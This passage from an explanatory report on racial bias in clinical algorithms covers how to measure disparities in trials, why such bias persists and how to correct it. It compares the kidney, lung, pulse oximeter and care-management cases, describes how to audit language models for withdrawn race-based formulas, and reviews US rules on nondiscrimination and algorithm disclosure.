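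A study has to measure an outcome that the tool doesn't distort. If a tool leads doctors to test more people in group Y, recorded diagnoses in that group will rise whether or not those patients are better off. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that used a better measure. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment failed within 14 days. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without a language model. Assigning clinicians instead of patients matters because a clinician who learns something from the model will apply that knowledge to later patients too.

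To study disparities, a hospital could use the same design, record each patient's group, and compare the tool's effect between groups. A hospital that has already decided to introduce the tool everywhere can still randomize the order in which clinics start using it. Each month, researchers compare the clinics that have the tool with those still waiting for it. A before-and-after comparison would mix the tool's effect with everything else that changed. At Stanford, for example, the wait for a kidney specialist tripled in four years.

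Clinicians' reliance on the tool may also change as they get used to it, so the first month's result may not last. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to define and measure effects under repeated use. A hospital can at least plan to repeat the comparison later, but it would need to keep some clinics without the tool until then.

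Numbers are the main obstacle. For a yes-or-no outcome, the earlier sample size formula extends to four groups of patients:

n per group ≈ 7.84 × (sum of the four values of p(1 − p)) ÷ (change in the gap)²

With the rates in the example, detecting a 2-point change requires about 13,400 patients who need treatment in each of the four groups, and detecting a 5-point change requires about 2,100 in each. Both figures assume that patients' outcomes are independent, which is not quite true of patients who share a clinician.

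Few hospitals could recruit that many patients alone, so the best opportunity is a rollout across a large health system or across several hospitals that agree in advance on which outcome to measure. A smaller hospital should still publish its results by group, with confidence intervals, so that others can pool them.

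## Why bias in an algorithm can last longer, and when it is easier to correct

Correcting a tool can take months or decades after a hospital learns that it is biased. In 1990, Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported that large errors in pulse oximeter readings were more common in Black patients than in White patients. Thirty-six years later, the American guidance on testing oximeters for this bias is still a draft. By contrast, the race coefficient in the kidney equation was gone from most American laboratory results about a year after a task force advised dropping it.

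### The same error at every visit

Doctors vary, so the second doctor a patient sees may notice what the first one missed. In the hospital example, clinicians working alone missed 40 of the 100 patients in group X who needed treatment, and algorithm A missed 25. Suppose the patients they miss come back and see a different doctor each time. If doctors' errors were independent, then:

patients still missed after k visits = 100 × 0.4^k

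That leaves 16 patients missed after two visits and 6 after three. The algorithm gives the same answer to the same data, so it still misses 25, more than the doctors miss after two visits.

Real doctors' errors are not independent, because some patients are hard for any doctor to diagnose and doctors read each other's notes. Suppose every doctor would miss the same 20 of the 100 patients, and each of the other 80 has a 25% chance of being missed at any visit. The doctors then miss 40 patients at first, 25 after two visits and 21 after three, so they end up only slightly better than the algorithm. An algorithm may also stop missing a patient who returns sicker, with new test results. New results could not remove the kidney coefficient's bias, because the coefficient raised every Black patient's estimate at every blood test for as long as the laboratory used the equation.

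Young and Matthews suggest that variation also makes an individual clinician's bias easier to notice. A hospital can compare a doctor's decisions with those of colleagues on the same ward, but it has no similar comparison for a single tool that scores every patient.

### One tool in many hospitals

A patient can also seek a second opinion at another hospital, but that helps less if both hospitals use the same software. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) reported that government-certified software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals. That figure covers many products, so it shows how far a shared fault could spread but is not evidence that one exists.

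The care-management tools are better evidence. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost, so a hospital that replaced UnitedHealth's product with a competitor's might well have bought a tool with the same bias.

All nine language models in the study of stigmatizing notes had the same bias, but those in the pain audit disagreed widely about the opioid dose for the same patient. A hospital that wants a second opinion from software should look for a tool trained to predict a different outcome, such as illness instead of cost.

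### Thresholds in law and guidelines

An equation is harder to change when other rules depend on its result. The American cotton dust standard has called for a race adjustment in lung tests since 1978, and Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that the current version still recommends a race-specific equation, although the medical societies now recommend one equation for everyone. Lung function results can also affect who may drive commercial vehicles, which drugs a patient with chronic lung disease gets and whether a surgeon will remove a lung cancer. Different bodies set those rules, and a medical society cannot rewrite them. (In the cotton mills, the old adjustment may still protect Black applicants, so its survival there is not necessarily a bias against them.)

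Laboratories' normal ranges can have the same effect without using race. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes patients who took azathioprine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Doctors monitor these patients' white blood cell counts and may stop the drug if they fall too low. But many people of African ancestry have a harmless blood trait, called Duffy null, that is associated with a lower count, and the normal range came largely from White populations. Some Black patients therefore had their dose cut or the drug stopped unnecessarily. Their doctors applied the range correctly, so a review of whether they followed the guideline would have found nothing wrong. A test for the trait would have identified the patients who could safely continue.

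### Records that train the next model

When doctors act on a biased score, their decisions enter the records, and a developer may train the next model on those records. Some evidence suggests that language models have learned from unequal care. Young and Matthews cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients from real cases. That matches the direction of the spending gap behind the care-management score. Both models are now obsolete, and the study does not show that one model's output changed the data used to train another.

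Correcting one algorithm can also cause errors in another that uses its results. The new kidney equation lowered estimates of kidney function for Black patients and raised them for other patients. If a hospital's model for predicting deaths was trained on the old estimates, its predictions will change when the laboratory switches equations, as if Black patients' kidneys had suddenly worsened and everyone else's had improved. The developer can prevent this by recalculating the old estimates from the stored creatinine results and retraining the model, but only if someone knows that the model uses those estimates.

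### The authority of a number

People may question an opinion more readily than a measurement, as the history of the spirometer illustrates. John Hutchinson, a life insurance company physician, helped establish the device as a credible instrument when he published measurements of 2,130 people in 1846. Thomas Jefferson had only asserted that Black people's lungs were different, but Samuel Cartwright could give a figure for the difference. After the American Civil War, Benjamin Gould reported that Black soldiers' lung capacity was 4–12% lower on average, and Charles Darwin drew on Gould's data in *The Descent of Man*. Adibi and Sadatsafavi recount this history but caution that later uses of race adjustment had different motives and effects.

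Prejudice was widespread before the spirometer, so the history cannot show how much spirometer measurements added to it. The trials of automation bias are stronger evidence because deliberately biased predictions made clinicians less accurate than they were without predictions.

Doctors can place the same trust in a reformed equation. The race-averaged lung equation makes an assumption about why groups differ, but a doctor who believes it makes none has little reason to check that assumption.

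### Testing and repairing an algorithm

Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the care-management study, argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Researchers can run a model on thousands of cases and measure its errors, and a developer can then change it for every patient at once.

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which serves over 9 million enrolled veterans at nearly 1,300 sites, is a good example. List and colleagues report that its Pittsburgh centre adopted the new kidney equation within 30 days of publication, and that all VHA laboratories had to adopt it by 1 April 2022, about six months after the task force's final report. Thousands of doctors began receiving different estimates without having to learn anything or change their habits.

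Its other tools took longer. One, which does not use race, estimates the risk of harm to patients prescribed opioids. In 2019 a team began developing a bias test, which it ran on the records of 4.2 million patients. Error rates differed by race, but that alone doesn't prove bias. The data also lacked some of the variables in the version doctors used, and results for small groups, such as American Indian patients, were hard to interpret. In late 2023 the team was still repeating the test on newer records and planning to compare possible remedies.

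A second tool predicts which veterans will die or need hospital care. It also leaves out race, but an unpublished analysis suggested that it underestimated Black veterans' risk of dying within a year. Age has the most influence on its prediction, and Black veterans die younger on average. Because there is no race coefficient to delete, researchers were instead trying to change how the model uses age without making it less accurate for everyone.

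There is much weaker evidence for bias training for clinicians than for the kidney change. Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested nine short interventions on a total of 6,321 people. All nine immediately improved scores on the implicit association test, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) pooled 492 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* and found that changing people's scores did not reliably change their behaviour.

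These studies mostly tested brief interventions on people who were not clinicians, so longer training in hospitals might work better. But the scores predict clinicians' decisions poorly, so they are a doubtful target for training. A hospital would probably do better to change its procedures. Clinics that used software to offer chlamydia and gonorrhea tests to everyone nearly eliminated a large racial difference in testing, regardless of their staff's attitudes.

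The repair of an algorithm may not last either. An auditor doesn't control when a vendor updates a language model it hosts, and the new version may bring the bias back, so the hospital has to repeat its test after every update.

### Four corrections compared

The table compares the two main cases with lung function equations and the care-management score. The warnings are early but may not be the first about each problem.

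| Tool | Early warning | Official action | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney equations | 2017: a hospital drops the race coefficient | 2021: task force recommends a new equation; 2022: transplant network bans race | Ban in force; most laboratories use the new equation |
| Lung function equations | 2012: study finds equal risk of death at equal lung volume | 2023: American Thoracic Society recommends one equation for everyone | Some occupational rules still use race |
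| Pulse oximeters | 1990: larger errors in Black patients | 2021: FDA warning; 2025: draft guidance | Guidance still a draft |
| Care-management score | 2019: study finds Black patients sicker at the same score | 2019: New York regulators demand proof of fairness or withdrawal | No national rule on which label vendors must use |

Bias seems easier to correct when race is a visible input to the algorithm. The kidney and lung equations both used race explicitly, so critics could say exactly what they wanted removed. Correction can still be slow, as the new recommendation for the lung equation came about 11 years after the 2012 study.

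An accurate reference measurement can reveal racial bias only if someone uses it to check each group separately. Researchers could compare oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements from the start, but the tests that regulators accepted were too weak to reveal the bias.

Bias in an algorithm is much easier to correct when an organization has the power to require the correction. The transplant network, for example, ordered every programme to search its records. The FDA has more power over oximeters than a medical society has over lung tests, but it has so far relied on guidance that manufacturers don't have to follow.

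Bias is also harder to correct when the biased tool is expensive to replace. A laboratory can change an equation in its software, but a hospital may have to buy hundreds of new oximeters. The care-management score was technically easy to fix, since a new label removed most of the bias. The larger obstacle was that the corrected score is less useful to an insurer that wants to predict spending.

The Veterans Health Administration allows a closer comparison because it faced both the kidney and the lung change. Both were software changes that it could order. It set a deadline for all its laboratories to adopt the new kidney equation. But seven months after the thoracic society's April 2023 recommendation, it was still analysing the new lung equation and consulting veterans, though some of its centres had already switched.

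That difference comes from what can be measured, not from power or the cost of software. Measured GFR had shown how accurate the new kidney equation was in each group, but no equivalent measurement can show how large a healthy person's lungs ought to be. List and colleagues explain that the organization wanted to know whether the new equation would create new disparities.

The lung result also affects veterans' disability pay, which comes from the same government department. According to the disputed 2024 projections, the new equation would add about $0.58 billion a year to combined payments to Black and White veterans. List and colleagues do not give cost as a reason for the delay, but any organization would want to study a change of that size before ordering it.

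Four well-known cases suggest that a correction is likely to be fast when the new version costs little, someone can measure its errors in each group, and the body in charge can impose it without reopening many other decisions. These cases cannot establish a general rule.

### Withdrawn formulas in language models

Even after a laboratory deletes the race coefficient from its software, the coefficient remains in two decades of textbooks and articles, and language models learn from such texts. In 2023 Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medical misconceptions, five times each, including how to calculate kidney function and lung capacity for Black patients. Young and Matthews recount that every model gave some discredited race-based answers, and none was consistent when asked again.

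Developers have since replaced those models, and Young and Matthews's November 2026 survey of earlier audits lists no repeat of the test on newer ones. The 2023 result is therefore poor evidence about current models. The more reassuring audits of pain treatment don't show whether current models still use withdrawn formulas, because a model can rate pain without using one.

A hospital could easily test a model itself, because the kidney equation gives an exact answer. It could ask the model for the eGFR of the 55-year-old man in the earlier worked example, changing only the race in his record. If the model consistently gives the 2009 equation's results for a Black man and a white man, it is still using the withdrawn coefficient.

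The test should also include questions that don't mention an equation, such as whether to refer the patient to a transplant centre, because a model might state the new formula when asked for it and still use the old one in its advice. Each question needs several repetitions because of the noise floor. The scoring must also distinguish between explaining an old formula and applying it. An answer is good if it describes the 2009 coefficient and adds that American laboratories have dropped it. For a lung test in a cotton mill, even recommending a race-specific equation may be correct.

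### The duty to look for bias

In the United States, much of the legal duty to find bias in clinical algorithms falls on the organizations that use them. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule under this law (Federal Register, 2024) has a section on "patient care decision support tools", which include simple flowcharts as well as AI. Hospitals and others covered by the rule must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools, according to the Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

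The specific duty to search applies to tools whose inputs measure race or another protected characteristic. A hospital carrying out that search would find the race coefficient in a kidney equation, but not the care-management score or the pulse oximeter, because neither used race. The general ban on discrimination still covers those two tools. A cautious hospital might also respond by removing race from every tool, which would make some models worse for Black patients, as it did with models that predict colorectal cancer.

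This part of the rule has survived so far. A federal court struck down provisions on gender identity in October 2025, and the section on decision tools is not among the provisions listed in the Federal Register notice (2026).

A related protection has weakened. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, following a similar rule from the Department of Justice (2025). Disparate impact means a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, notes that HHS issued its rule without asking for public comment.

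HHS argued that the law forbids only intentional discrimination, and that liability for unequal results encouraged organizations to balance their numbers by race. This concern has some basis, because even a well-calibrated algorithm can have unequal error rates. But a rule limited to intentional discrimination would miss much of the bias in clinical algorithms. The developers of the care-management score had it predict cost because their customers wanted to forecast spending, and this could disadvantage Black patients without anyone intending it. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, but that helps little when nobody intended to discriminate. Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination, so the change may also narrow what HHS enforces under Section 1557.

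A separate rule gave hospitals information about the algorithms in their software. HHS said in 2023 that the rule would let users assess those algorithms for fairness, validity and safety. Since January 2025, developers of certified health software with a predictive tool have had to disclose 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known risks are. Developers also had to manage those risks.

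In October 2026 the government's health technology office, ONC, finalized a rule removing both requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer have to show federal certifiers how they monitor models for possible drift in performance. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

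ONC justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that the work involved discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule already deal with safety and fairness. When it proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The estimated $1.55 billion saving is for the whole package, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so the disclosures account for only part of it.

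Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the disclosures. Some replied that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and supervise software, not doctors at the bedside. That seems right, because a buyer who learned that a care-management tool predicted cost could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of illness before any patient received a score. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review. For those tools, the main federal safeguard is the nondiscrimination rule, which requires a hospital to look for bias in a product whose vendor no longer has to disclose what is in it.

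Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval for certain treatments shows what outsiders can learn from records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain documents about the trial. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The AI wasn't necessarily wrong in those cases, because a cautious system may send doubtful cases to a person on purpose. The figures don't compare racial groups, but an investigator who had the patients' race could do so, because the records include both the AI's answer and the final decision.

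Hospitals can keep similar records and require the 31 disclosures in their contracts. A large health system probably has enough bargaining power to get these disclosures, but a small hospital may have to buy the tool without them.
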